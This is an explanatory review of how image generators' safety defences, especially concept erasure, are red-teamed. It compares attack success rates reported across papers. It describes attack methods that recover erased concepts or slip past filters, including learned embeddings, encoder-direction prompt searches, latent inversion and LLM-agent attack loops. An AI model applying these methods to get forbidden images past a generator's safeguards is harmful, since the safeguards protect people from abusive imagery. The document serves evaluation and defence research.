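# Continuous Red-Team Evaluation of Image Generators: How Defences Are Tested Against New Attacks

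## How image generators are guarded and how attacks on them are scored

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and the image generator inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its products. Developers forbid some kinds of picture, such as sexual images of minors or extremist propaganda, and add defences to stop their models from producing them.

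Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an image generator break its own rules, to find and measure its failures. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce a forbidden image. Developers tend to cite a low ASR as evidence that a defence works. But new attacks keep appearing and the models change every few months, so a rate measured in spring may no longer hold in autumn. Continuous red-team evaluation is an attempt to keep the measurement current.

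### From prompt to picture

Most research on attacks and defences concerns latent diffusion models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) explains their design using the example of Stable Diffusion, which has a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder.

First, the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Together these lists form the embedding, which is the only form in which the denoising network receives the prompt. Phrases with related meanings tend to get similar numbers. This helps the model draw what people mean, but it also helps an attacker, who may find an innocent-looking phrase whose embedding is close to that of a forbidden one.

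Next the model fills a small grid with random noise. This grid, called the latent, is a compressed representation of the picture. One half of a separately trained autoencoder shrinks images into latents during training, and the other half expands latents back into images. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, adopted this arrangement to save computation, since training a powerful diffusion model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days.

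The denoising network then takes the noisy latent and the embedding and estimates which part of the latent is noise. The model removes some of it and repeats the step until a clean latent remains. At every step the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the model combines them as

estimate without prompt + α × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt),

where α is greater than 1. This formula, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. When the noise is gone, the decoder expands the latent into a full picture.

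Newer models mostly keep the same overall design but change its components. In the models that *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) covers, the denoiser is a transformer trained by flow matching. Training mixes a clean latent x₀ with noise ε as (1−σ)x₀ + σε, and the network learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from image to noise, which generation then follows in reverse. *Lens* (2026) adds a language model that rewrites vague requests into detailed prompts before encoding. Some products use a different design. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes 4o image generation as autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece in sequence, much as a language model builds a sentence. Attacks that search over a diffusion model's latents have no direct equivalent there, but attacks that only send prompts can still be tried.

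A diffusion model starts each run from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a prompt that fails nine times in testing can succeed on the tenth.

### Where the defences act

Developers can intervene earliest in the training data, by removing explicit pictures before the model learns from them. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) gives Stable Diffusion 2.1 as an example. Removing the pictures after training means retraining the model. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) says that retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 hours on A100 processors, with no guarantee that the problem images go away.

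*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) lists prompt filters and image filters as the most common defences in deployed systems. A prompt filter checks the request before it reaches the text encoder and can refuse it, but it has to predict from the words alone what the image will show. An image filter checks the picture after decoding and can withhold it, however odd the prompt's wording, but only if it detects the content it is meant to block.

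Safety training and concept erasure act on the model itself, which sits between the two filters. They change its weights so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, style or kind of content, for instance by training the denoising network to respond to a forbidden phrase as it would to a harmless one. Kim and Qi also count as erasure some methods that leave the weights alone and adjust the embedding or the guidance formula during generation. Whoever runs the model can switch off these adjustments, whereas changed weights are part of every copy of the model.

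Commercial services combine several of these defences. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtered training data, a language model that checks each request before it reaches the generator, and a second model that checks the text, any uploaded picture and then the finished image. OpenAI tested the combined defences with prompts its staff designed to provoke violations. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture and the defences blocked 21.9%. The remaining 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden image.

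The 1.09% average covers very different situations, so it is a poor guide to how well the filters work once the model has started to draw something it shouldn't. For sexual content, the filters blocked 89.1% of the prompts, 10.4% gave a harmless picture and 0.52% got through. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the filters blocked 10.2%, 86.9% gave a harmless picture and 2.86% got through. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a forbidden image, the filters missed about 0.6% of the dangerous cases in the first category and about 22% in the second. The true miss rates could be higher, because some blocked prompts would presumably have given harmless pictures. OpenAI also warns that the varying sample sizes limit the precision of the category figures.

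Adding layers also causes more acceptable requests to be refused. OpenAI tested 4o image generation by replaying thousands of conversations from human red-teamers. With only the prompt and output blocks active, the system avoided a violation in 95.5% of cases. When the chat model could refuse as well, that rose to 97.1%, but the score for not refusing acceptable requests fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. Because a system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, an ASR means little without a refusal rate.

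### What the attacker can see, change and try

Every ASR depends on assumptions about what the attacker can see, what they can change and how many attempts they have. The threat model states these assumptions. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) classifies published attacks in much the same way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about language models, argues that a threat model should also specify a precise criterion of success and a distribution of goals, meaning which forbidden things the attacker asks for and how often. Two tests of the same generator can produce different ASRs simply because one used mostly prompts for nudity and the other mostly prompts for gore.

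A white-box attacker has the model's weights, so they can calculate how a tiny change in the input would change the picture, and can search over embeddings or starting latents as well as words. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Some attacks fall between the two. Kim and Qi describe several that tune prompts against a public text encoder such as CLIP, without using the target's denoising network. These attacks rely on the target encoding text in a similar way, which it often does because many generators use a public encoder.

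The query budget is the number of attempts the attacker gets. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) allows up to 20 rounds of three images for each starting prompt, or 60 images in total. That is a large budget by research standards, but an attacker with a script could make far more attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise language-model tests for the same gap, since most benchmarks allow one or a few attempts while attackers can automate thousands.

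An adaptive attack takes the particular defence into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, gives the classic definition, in which the attacker starts work after the defence is complete, knows how it works, and is limited only by the threat model. Adaptive attacks can also be black-box. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests AI agents that browse the web, the adaptive attacker queries the defended agent as a black box for up to 10 rounds and uses the replies to refine the attack. The non-adaptive attacker uses one fixed page and knows nothing about the defence. Many evaluations include only non-adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the now common practice in language-model research of testing defences on fixed collections of attack prompts that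 worked against some earlier model.

Releasing a model's weights gives white-box access to everyone who downloads them. The downloader can leave out the image filter, which is a separate program, make as many pictures as their hardware allows and train the model further on whatever they like. Nobody else sees the attempts, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Only defences inside the weights have much chance against a hostile user, and even those have to survive retraining. Kim and Qi call access to a diffusion model's internals rare in real-world scenarios. That seems fair for hosted services but not for Stable Diffusion, whose internals are public.

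On a hosted service, the attacker gets either an image or a refusal, and often cannot tell which layer refused. The operator can log requests, limit their number, change a filter overnight and close accounts. OpenAI, for example, reports that it suspends accounts in some cases of continuing biological misuse. The same opacity also hinders outside testers, who cannot tell whether the system has changed between tests.

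A defence that withstands white-box attackers should also withstand weaker attackers with the same goals. The reverse does not hold, so a low ASR on a hosted service is no evidence that the same model would be safe to release.

### Counting successes

Researchers compute at least two different things under the name ASR. The per-image rate is the number of forbidden images divided by the number of images. The per-prompt rate is the share of prompts for which at least one image, out of some number of tries, is forbidden. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) makes a single image for each of about 27,650 prompts, so there the two rates coincide. They come apart in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, where one bad picture among the three in a round is enough. A success there also requires that the prompt pass a text filter and that the judge flag the picture.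 (The judge is the person, classifier or model that decides whether an output is a violation, and judges make mistakes.)

If every image has the same chance p of being forbidden, independently of the others, then k images are all harmless with probability (1−p)^k. The per-prompt rate, the chance that at least one of them is forbidden, is therefore 1−(1−p)^k. If p is 5%, three images per prompt give a per-prompt rate of 1−0.95³, or about 14%. With the same model and defences, the rate rises to about 40% with ten images and 95% with sixty.

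Chouldechova and colleagues found this confusion in published work on language models. One study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for a rival, but the first figure came from the best of 392 responses to each request and the second from a single response. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 0.98. They also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to the chat model Llama 2 7B, using no attack technique and a setting that makes its answers very random. About 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The original study had reported 31% for a single try on the same model. The comparison is inexact because the settings and judges differed, but a new attack that needs 50 tries should do better than sending the unaltered request 50 times before anyone calls it strong.

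Real attempts are not fully independent, and the formula can mislead for that reason too. For one fixed prompt on an unchanging diffusion model it is about right, because each run starts from fresh noise. Across a whole set of prompts it usually isn't, since some prompts nearly always work and others never do. Here are three imaginary generators, each with a per-image rate of 5%:

| How the 5% arises | 1 image per prompt | 3 images | 10 images |
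|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 5% of the time | 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% |
| One prompt in ten works half the time, the rest never | 5% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| One prompt in twenty always works, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For plain repetition, putting the average p into the formula gives an upper bound, and the true per-prompt rate is lower if p varies between prompts. Other dependencies complicate this. A prompt filter that refuses a request usually stops all three images, and a judge with a systematic error repeats it on similar pictures. An attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed the bound, because their later attempts are better than their first.

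Feng and colleagues account for the unevenness by fitting a curve (a Beta distribution) to the chances of success across requests. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that never succeed shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have a success chance close to zero. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline method. They also found that the weaker of two attacks on a single try had overtaken the other by 15 tries, so which attack is best can depend on the query budget. These results are for language models, and they caution that their fitted values are specific to one dataset and one test set-up. Image testers could use the same method but would have to fit it to their own data.

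A similar problem arises when testers use several attacks. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of prompts, the defence may fail on 30% to 60% of them, depending on the overlap. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the most damaging attack for each item and then averaging. For a generator, this means counting a prompt as a failure of the defence if any attack succeeds on it.

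### One-off and continuous evaluation

A one-off evaluation runs a chosen set of attacks against one version of a system and reports the result. Even a sound result can quickly become outdated. OpenAI states that its Images 2.5 findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the model and safeguards it evaluated. OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) in April and the 2.5 card in September. On 4 November it released Images 2.6, which can also make animated GIFs, and a test set of still pictures does not cover those.

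A continuous evaluation keeps its tests ready to run and repeats them when an attack, the model or the defence changes. When a new attack appears, testers run it against the current defence. When the developer replaces the model, testers rerun the old attacks to see whether an old failure has returned, which is called a regression test. When the defence changes, testers also have to study it and design a new attack, because by the 2018 definition an attack on a modified defence is adaptive only if it takes the modification into account. OpenAI's replay of old red-team conversations is an easy way to run a regression test, because the conversations are already on file. It cannot replace a new adaptive attack, because the people who wrote those conversations did not know about later defences.

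## Concept erasure: reported robustness and what later attacks found

Concept erasure is a good case study because readers can follow one defence from the paper that introduced it through each later test. Researchers have been attacking the same few methods since 2023, mostly on the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erased subjects include nudity, violence, painters' styles and cartoon characters, along with harmless things such as churches and garbage trucks, which standard image classifiers can recognise.

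### Two early methods

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the first methods, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. ESD reuses the guidance formula from the previous section with the sign reversed: it trains a copy of the denoising network to move away from the prompt instead of towards it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a later erasure paper, gives the training loss as

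L = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − (ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)])‖².

Here ε_θ is the noise estimate from the copy being trained, ε_θ* is the estimate from the frozen original, x_t is the noisy latent at step t, c is the text naming the concept, and η sets how strongly training steers the copy away from that concept. The method needs no images because the original model supplies the targets. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where text enters the denoising network, and suits artists' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and suits subjects such as nudity, which should disappear regardless of the prompt.

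*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested ESD on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 ordinary prompts. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, whose developers had filtered the training data. A poster by Materzyńska, Gandikota and colleagues for the same work reports that ESD erased more nudity than that filtering did. The paper's abstract says that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This was meant as a contrast with defences that act during generation, which a user can delete from the code. The claim holds in that narrow sense, but as a general claim it was disproved after five months. Kim and Qi's 2025 survey still described ESD as making erased concepts irrecoverable.

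UCE (Unified Concept Editing) involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only the matrices that turn text embeddings into the "keys" and "values" of the cross-attention layers. Roughly, the keys determine which parts of the picture a word applies to, and the values what it contributes there. For each such matrix W, UCE minimises

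Σ ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖².

The first sum covers the concepts to erase, each with a harmless target v_i*, and the second covers concepts to preserve. To erase a painter, the target is whatever the old matrix gave for a general word such as "art". To tone down nudity, it is the output for an empty prompt. The best W has an exact formula,

W = (Σ v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ W_old c_j c_jᵀ) A⁻¹, with A = Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ,

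and computing it takes less than a minute. After erasing 100 artists at once, the model scored 30.08 for how well its pictures matched their prompts, against 31.32 before the edit. With 500 artists the score fell to 21.06 and the pictures were visibly breaking down by other measures too.

The formula also gives away which inputs the edit leaves alone. Suppose UCE erases a single concept c. For any other embedding e, a little algebra gives the change in the layer's output as

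(v* − W_old c) × (cᵀ A⁻¹ e).

The second factor is a single number that measures how much e overlaps with c. When it is zero, the layer treats e as it did before. UCE changes nothing else in the model, so if an embedding with no overlap produced churches before, it still does. Experiments are needed to show whether such embeddings exist.

### The first attacks, 2023–24

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), by Minh Pham and colleagues, describes concept inversion, an attack that searches for inputs that bring back erased concepts. It uses textual inversion, a technique for personalising image generators. The attacker freezes the erased model and adjusts a new embedding until the model's noise estimates fit a set of pictures of the erased subject. The embedding corresponds to no word in the vocabulary, and finding it requires white-box access.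 Pham and colleagues tried the attack on seven erasure methods that had passed the usual test. On the I2P prompts, the average count of detected body parts was 26.21 for the erased models and 99.75 for the original.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, later tested erasure on ten kinds of object and three painters' styles. With UCE, the erased concept appeared in 4.4% of pictures made with ordinary prompts and 71.2% of those made with a learned embedding. The rate rose from 3.6% to 65.9% for ESD-x and from 1.0% to 31.8% for ESD-u.

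Other attacks use only existing tokens, so they produce prompts that anyone could type, though usually odd ones. P4D (Prompting4Debugging) searches for a token sequence that makes the erased model's noise estimates match the original model's. UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't need the original model, because it scores a candidate by how well it helps the erased model remove noise from a picture of the forbidden subject. Both attacks need white-box access during the search.

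Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion need only a public text encoder, so an attacker can prepare prompts with either method without querying the target model. Ring-A-Bell encodes pairs of prompts that differ in whether they mention the forbidden subject, and subtracts one encoding from the other to get a direction for that subject. It then searches for a prompt whose encoding lies along that direction. MMA-Diffusion searches for prompts that have nearly the same encoding as a forbidden request but leave out the words that would identify it.

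Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, bring many of the results together. For ESD they give these success rates, with one picture per prompt:

| Erased subject | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 14% | 26% | 75% | 80% |
| Violence | 27% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| Van Gogh's style | 4% | 12% | 26% | 36% |
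| Church | 16% | 30% | 58% | 68% |
| Parachute | 6% | 8% | 48% | 60% |

Without erasure, all three attacks reach 100% for nudity, so ESD does give some protection, but anyone looking only at the first column would badly misjudge how much. Results also differ widely between papers. Yin and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell recovered nudity from ESD 26% of the time. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the same detector and threshold and got 79% on one of their Ring-A-Bell prompt sets. Both papers count successes in much the same way, so the gap probably comes from the prompts or from how each team trained ESD.

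Lee and colleagues' results for nudity also make the methods hard to rank. MMA-Diffusion succeeded 67.9% of the time on the unedited model, 57.4% on ESD and 11.6% on UCE. The rates for UnlearnDiffAtk were 78.2%, 74.7% and 35.2% respectively. UCE resisted both attacks far better than ESD did, although Lu and colleagues found UCE more vulnerable than ESD to learned embeddings for objects and styles.

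### Training against the attack

The obvious reply was to attack the model during erasure and then erase whatever the attack turned up. Yin and colleagues write the scheme as two alternating problems:

1. Find the adversarial embedding c_adv that minimises L_adv(c_adv; θ), with the weights θ fixed.
2. Find the weights θ that minimise L_era(θ; c_adv), with the embedding fixed.

L_era is an erasure loss of the kind ESD uses. In the common version, L_adv is E‖n − Φ_θ(z_t, t, c_adv)‖², the model Φ_θ's average squared error when it estimates the noise n in a noisy picture z_t of the target. Textual inversion minimises the same loss, so the defender is running a version of the attack.

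RACE and AdvUnlearn both work this way, though AdvUnlearn also penalises changes to unrelated prompts. Computing the average error exactly at every step would be very slow, so AdvUnlearn estimates it from one fresh random sample per step, and RACE from one sample that it reuses throughout. Yin and colleagues tested how this shortcut affects the attack by scoring how closely the resulting pictures resembled the target subject. Attacks using ten samples per step scored 26.22, compared with 24.97 for one fresh sample per step and 23.79 for one reused sample. Both defences were therefore trained against weaker attacks than an attacker with more time can run.

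RACE and AdvUnlearn resisted prompt attacks much better than ESD. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on ESD 80% of the time, on RACE 47% and on AdvUnlearn 21%. Both defences reduced picture quality, which most papers measure with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated pictures and real ones, where lower is better. The original model scored 14.05, AdvUnlearn 15.04 and RACE 16.05. The loss of quality varies a lot with the subject erased, and RACE scored 26.13 after erasing garbage trucks.

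Yin and colleagues' method, S-GRACE, reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 12.7% for nudity, with an FID of 15.01. It did much worse on broad subjects such as "illegal activity", where the same attack succeeded 73.5% of the time, roughly twice the unedited model's rate on ordinary prompts about that subject. When they removed the terms that keep the rest of the model intact, the attack success rate fell to 0% in both cases, but the FID rose to around 90, and they point out that a model that can't draw coherent pictures is trivially robust.

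By then concept inversion was already a published attack, and AdvUnlearn and RACE did little to stop it. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, erased three characters, Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2D2, and compared concept inversion with UnlearnDiffAtk. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the characters from AdvUnlearn 3% of the time and from RACE 6% of the time. Concept inversion recovered them 95% of the time from both, close to the 97% it achieved on the unedited model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE is also vulnerable to concept inversion.

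STEREO, a third adversarial-training method, did resist the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recovered the three characters from it only 3% of the time. STEREO runs concept inversion on the model, erases the embedding it finds, and repeats both steps on the resulting model. Then it returns to the original model and erases all the embeddings together.

They also tried to explain why. After erasing one learned embedding of a concept, they found that other embeddings pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of 0.6 or more) also stopped working. Running inversion again produced a working embedding whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. They concluded that a concept occupies a space of several dimensions, and that erasure has to cover the whole space. The space spanned by three learned embeddings reached the 0.6 similarity threshold for most later ones. The attack results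 supported this prediction, as concept inversion succeeded 85.32% of the time when STEREO erased two embeddings and 3.21% of the time when it erased three.

That is a large drop, and the result is the best available explanation of why RACE and AdvUnlearn failed. Both erase what a search over existing tokens finds, but new embeddings can lie well outside the area that search covers. The 0.6 threshold, however, comes from a small experiment with five concepts and one base method on one old model. Three embeddings might not be enough for a subject as varied as violence.

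Studies disagree on how much STEREO degrades a model's other images. Nguyen and colleagues measured an FID of about 27, against about 17 for the original model. Yin and colleagues measured 15.70 after erasing nudity and 16.19 after erasing Van Gogh's style, against 14.05 for the original. The two teams erased mostly different subjects and ran different quality tests, and Nguyen and colleagues had to reimplement the method. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that STEREO does damage other content, at least for objects and styles. After STEREO had erased one subject, a classifier recognised the other subjects in 52.8% of pictures, against 75.0% after UCE.

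SuMa is designed to avoid this damage. Like STEREO, it collects several learned embeddings, but it maps them onto a nearby harmless concept, such as an ordinary cat for Grumpy Cat, whereas STEREO pushes them away without a target. Concept inversion recovered Van Gogh's style from SuMa 5% of the time, with an FID close to the original, and the three characters 17% of the time, with an FID of 22.34. Nguyen and colleagues used the same attack to build and test SuMa, though with different pictures, and they say SuMa works less well for sexual content.

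### Starting from somewhere other than a prompt

All these attacks feed the model some kind of text, real or invented, but image generators also take other inputs. Editing tools start from a picture, and personalisation tools let people load embeddings that someone else has trained. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used these other inputs to test ESD, UCE and an adversarially trained method called Receler on ten everyday subjects, including airplanes and dogs.

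| How the request arrives | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Latent inverted on the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Latent inverted on the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

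The tester inverts a latent by running the denoising process backwards on a picture until it is nearly noise. The erased model then runs forwards from that noise, with an empty prompt in the cases shown. Adversarial training protected Receler against Ring-A-Bell, which searches over prompts, but not against latent inversion.

These last results matter for an editing service, where somebody might upload a forbidden picture and ask for a variation, but they are weaker evidence that the erased model could have drawn an airplane by itself. The attacker starts with a picture of an airplane, and the inverted latent contains most of that picture. Weng and colleagues note that the output keeps comparable quality to the reference. They describe inversion on the original model as black-box, but the attacker still has to give the target model a latent or an embedding, which a text-only website doesn't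 accept.

They also propose a fix called IRECE. Partway through generation, it uses the model's attention to find the part of the latent that corresponds to the erased subject, and replaces that part with fresh noise. In the worst case, with latents inverted on the erased model, the rate fell to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. Because IRECE runs during generation, anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

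Lu and colleagues designed tests that give the model less information about the erased concept. In diffusion completion, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. The picture usually shows little after five steps, but the erased subject still came back in 42.7% of UCE's pictures and 37.8% of ESD-x's. RECE extends UCE by repeating the edit on embeddings that bring the concept back. UnlearnDiffAtk had succeeded on RECE only 7.2% of the time, but diffusion completion succeeded 36.5% of the time. Against STEREO, completion succeeded 3.2% of the time after five steps and 21.2% after ten.

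Their other new test, noise-based probing, adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so that generation departs further from its usual path. It requires no search over inputs and no example picture. The erased subject reappeared in 21.9% of UCE's pictures, 30.7% of ESD-x's and 27.7% of ESD-u's. Lu and colleagues ran the probe several times and kept the picture most like the erased subject, which raises the rate as any extra attempts would. But part of the effect appears even with ordinary amounts of noise. Standard samplers that add some randomness at each step produced the erased subject between 13% and 21% of the time for the same three methods, while the deterministic sampler that people normally use with them almost never did. The rates first reported for these methods therefore partly reflected the choice of sampler, which is not usually considered a defence.

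Another test, inpainting, blanks out part of a picture of the subject and has the erased model fill it in. The classifier recognised the subject in 61.7% to 69.1% of pictures across all the erasure methods, against 77.7% for the unedited model. I would put little weight on these high rates as evidence that erasure failed, because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part the testers had supplied.

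### Editing only the text encoder

Lee and colleagues' method, HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection), retrains only the first block of the text encoder, so that the encoder's final output for a forbidden phrase represents something harmless. It does not change the denoising network. One version, HiRM-S, uses a related general term as the target, such as "painting" for Van Gogh.

On two of Lu and colleagues' tests, testers recovered 9.4% of the subjects erased by HiRM-S using completion after five steps, and 7.0% using noise-based probing. The figures for UCE were 42.7% and 21.9%. STEREO did better than HiRM-S on both tests, at 3.2% and 1.1%, but harmed unrelated subjects far more. A classifier recognised unrelated subjects in 81.1% of HiRM-S's pictures and 52.8% of STEREO's. The 81.1% is a little suspicious, because Lu and colleagues' unedited model scored only 78.0% on the same subjects.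 Lee and colleagues copied the rival figures from Lu and colleagues' earlier paper, so some of the difference may come from the set-up. Their comparison also omits learned embeddings, which Lu and colleagues had found to be the strongest test overall.

HiRM also works on Flux, a newer generator that shares a text encoder with older models. The most useful result on Flux came from combining HiRM with other defences. On one prompt set, adding HiRM's other version, HiRM-R, to ESD cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate at recovering nudity from 41.1% to 12.6%. Adding it to EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for Flux, cut the rate from 29.5% to 3.2%. But adding it to another method, Concept Ablation, slightly raised MMA-Diffusion's success rate, from 3.2% to 4.4%.

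### Tests run by language-model agents

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, automated the search for ways to bring back erased concepts. In their system, STACE, one agent proposes a method, drawing on summaries of published papers, a second criticises the proposal, and a third writes and runs the code. The system uses the results to develop the next proposal. For each erased concept, STACE tried ten proposals and generated ten images with each.

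When STACE attacked ESD, 51.1% of the pictures showed the erased concept, averaged over ten concepts. The rates ranged from 92% for birds and 90% for Van Gogh's style to 17% for Superman. Simply asking GPT-5 for adversarial prompts recovered Van Gogh's style 0% of the time, so STACE's repeated attempts and reading helped. On violence, however, STACE succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 69% for JailFuzzer, an older agent-based tool.

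Xue and colleagues also counted how many proposals worked at least once:

| Erasure method | Proposals that worked | Proposals whose code ran |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, 200 epochs | 68% | 92% |
| ESD, 500 epochs | 39% | 71% |
| UCE | 57% | 100% |
| SalUn | 50% | 94% |
| MACE | 34% | 73% |

Longer training made ESD look much stronger, but some of the apparent improvement came from STACE proposals whose code failed to run. Among proposals that ran, about 74% worked after 200 epochs and 55% after 500. Counting successful proposals also favours the attacker, because one flagged picture out of ten is enough, so the picture-level rates are safer to compare. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pictures, about 40% of useless proposals would count as successes, by the formula for repeated attempts in the previous section.

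### The results side by side

The table compares two results for each defence, one from the kind of test it was built for or first faced and one from a later or different test.

| Defence | Built for or first tested on | Later or different test | Success rate, first → later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk, nudity | 14% → 80% | Yin and colleagues |
| UCE | Ordinary prompts | Learned embeddings, objects and styles | 4.4% → 71.2% | Lu and colleagues |
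| RACE | Token searches | Concept inversion, characters | 6% → 95% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| AdvUnlearn | Token searches | Concept inversion, characters | 3% → 95% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Receler | Adversarial prompts | Inverted latents, everyday subjects | 14.8% → 94.4% | Weng and colleagues |
| STEREO | Concept inversion | Completion after ten steps, objects and styles | 6.3% → 21.2% | Lu and colleagues |
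| HiRM-S | Adversarial prompts, nudity | Completion after five steps, objects and styles | 0–19% → 9.4% | Lee and colleagues |

The rows for ESD, UCE, RACE and AdvUnlearn describe methods from 2023 and 2024, not the current state of the art. STEREO and HiRM-S have held up better, but they have also faced fewer independent attacks.

### Removed, or only blocked?

Lu and colleagues distinguish destruction-based removal, where erasure destroys the model's ability to draw the subject, from guidance-based avoidance, where it only stops the usual words from producing the subject. Their results put UCE and ESD mostly in the second group, because the subject comes back under nearly every kind of test. The algebra for UCE supports this conclusion, since the edit leaves any embedding without overlap unchanged.

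Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing the subject, is the best candidate for real removal. Learned embeddings recovered the subject from it 0.6% of the time, and completion after five steps did so 1.1% of the time. Lu and colleagues also found that as the erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent tended to settle on one consistent substitute, as if the prompt still guided the model toward the subject and it produced the nearest thing it could draw. ESD produced a wide variety of pictures, as if there were no prompt. But gradient ascent also cut recognition of unrelated subjects to 52.2%, so some of its robustness may come from general damage to the model. In single cases, the noise probe still recovered a church from gradient ascent and from STEREO after textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

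None of these tests directly measures how much of an erased subject remains in a model, however. Textual inversion was designed to teach a generator new subjects from example pictures, so a successful attack may have supplied some of the subject itself. An embedding is tiny compared with the model, so it is unlikely to hold the whole subject, but a proper control would run the same attack on a model that had never seen the subject in training. Nguyen and colleagues also found that when they edited only the cross-attention layers, concept inversion found embeddings that produced the erased subject in the edited model but not in the original, so the attack was using a route that didn't exist before the edit.

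A low score doesn't prove that a concept has been removed either. HiRM edits the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged, so everything that network learned about churches must still be there. HiRM-S still did better than UCE and ESD on completion and noise-based probing, because both tests pass the prompt through the edited encoder. Someone with the weights could put the original encoder back.

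Blocking a concept may be enough for a hosted service that accepts only text, provided that the operator tests the ways users can try to reach it. It isn't enough when the model's weights are public, because users can then try any method of reaching the concept and can also retrain the model. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few samples revived erased concepts.

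## Why defences built against known attacks fail against later ones

A developer tests a defence on the attacks that exist at the time and then makes a claim about attackers in general. The claim is much broader than the evidence. Suppose x is a forbidden request drawn from a distribution D, and A is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a gets a forbidden image for request x within the query budget, and 0 if it doesn't. A claim that attackers can succeed on at most a share ε of requests means

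E_(x∼D) [ max_(a∈A) s(a, x) ] ≤ ε.

What the developer has measured is

(1/n) Σ max_(a∈K) s(a, x_i) ≤ ε,

where K is a short list of known attacks and the sum runs over n test requests.

The second formula uses n sampled requests instead of the whole distribution, and a confidence interval can cover the resulting error. It also takes the maximum over K, which is only part of A, and this can only lower the result. Apart from sampling error, the true rate is therefore at least as high as the measured one. Testing more requests doesn't close this gap, and a confidence interval can't cover it because K isn't a random sample of A. K consists of attacks that people happened to think of, mostly to beat earlier systems.

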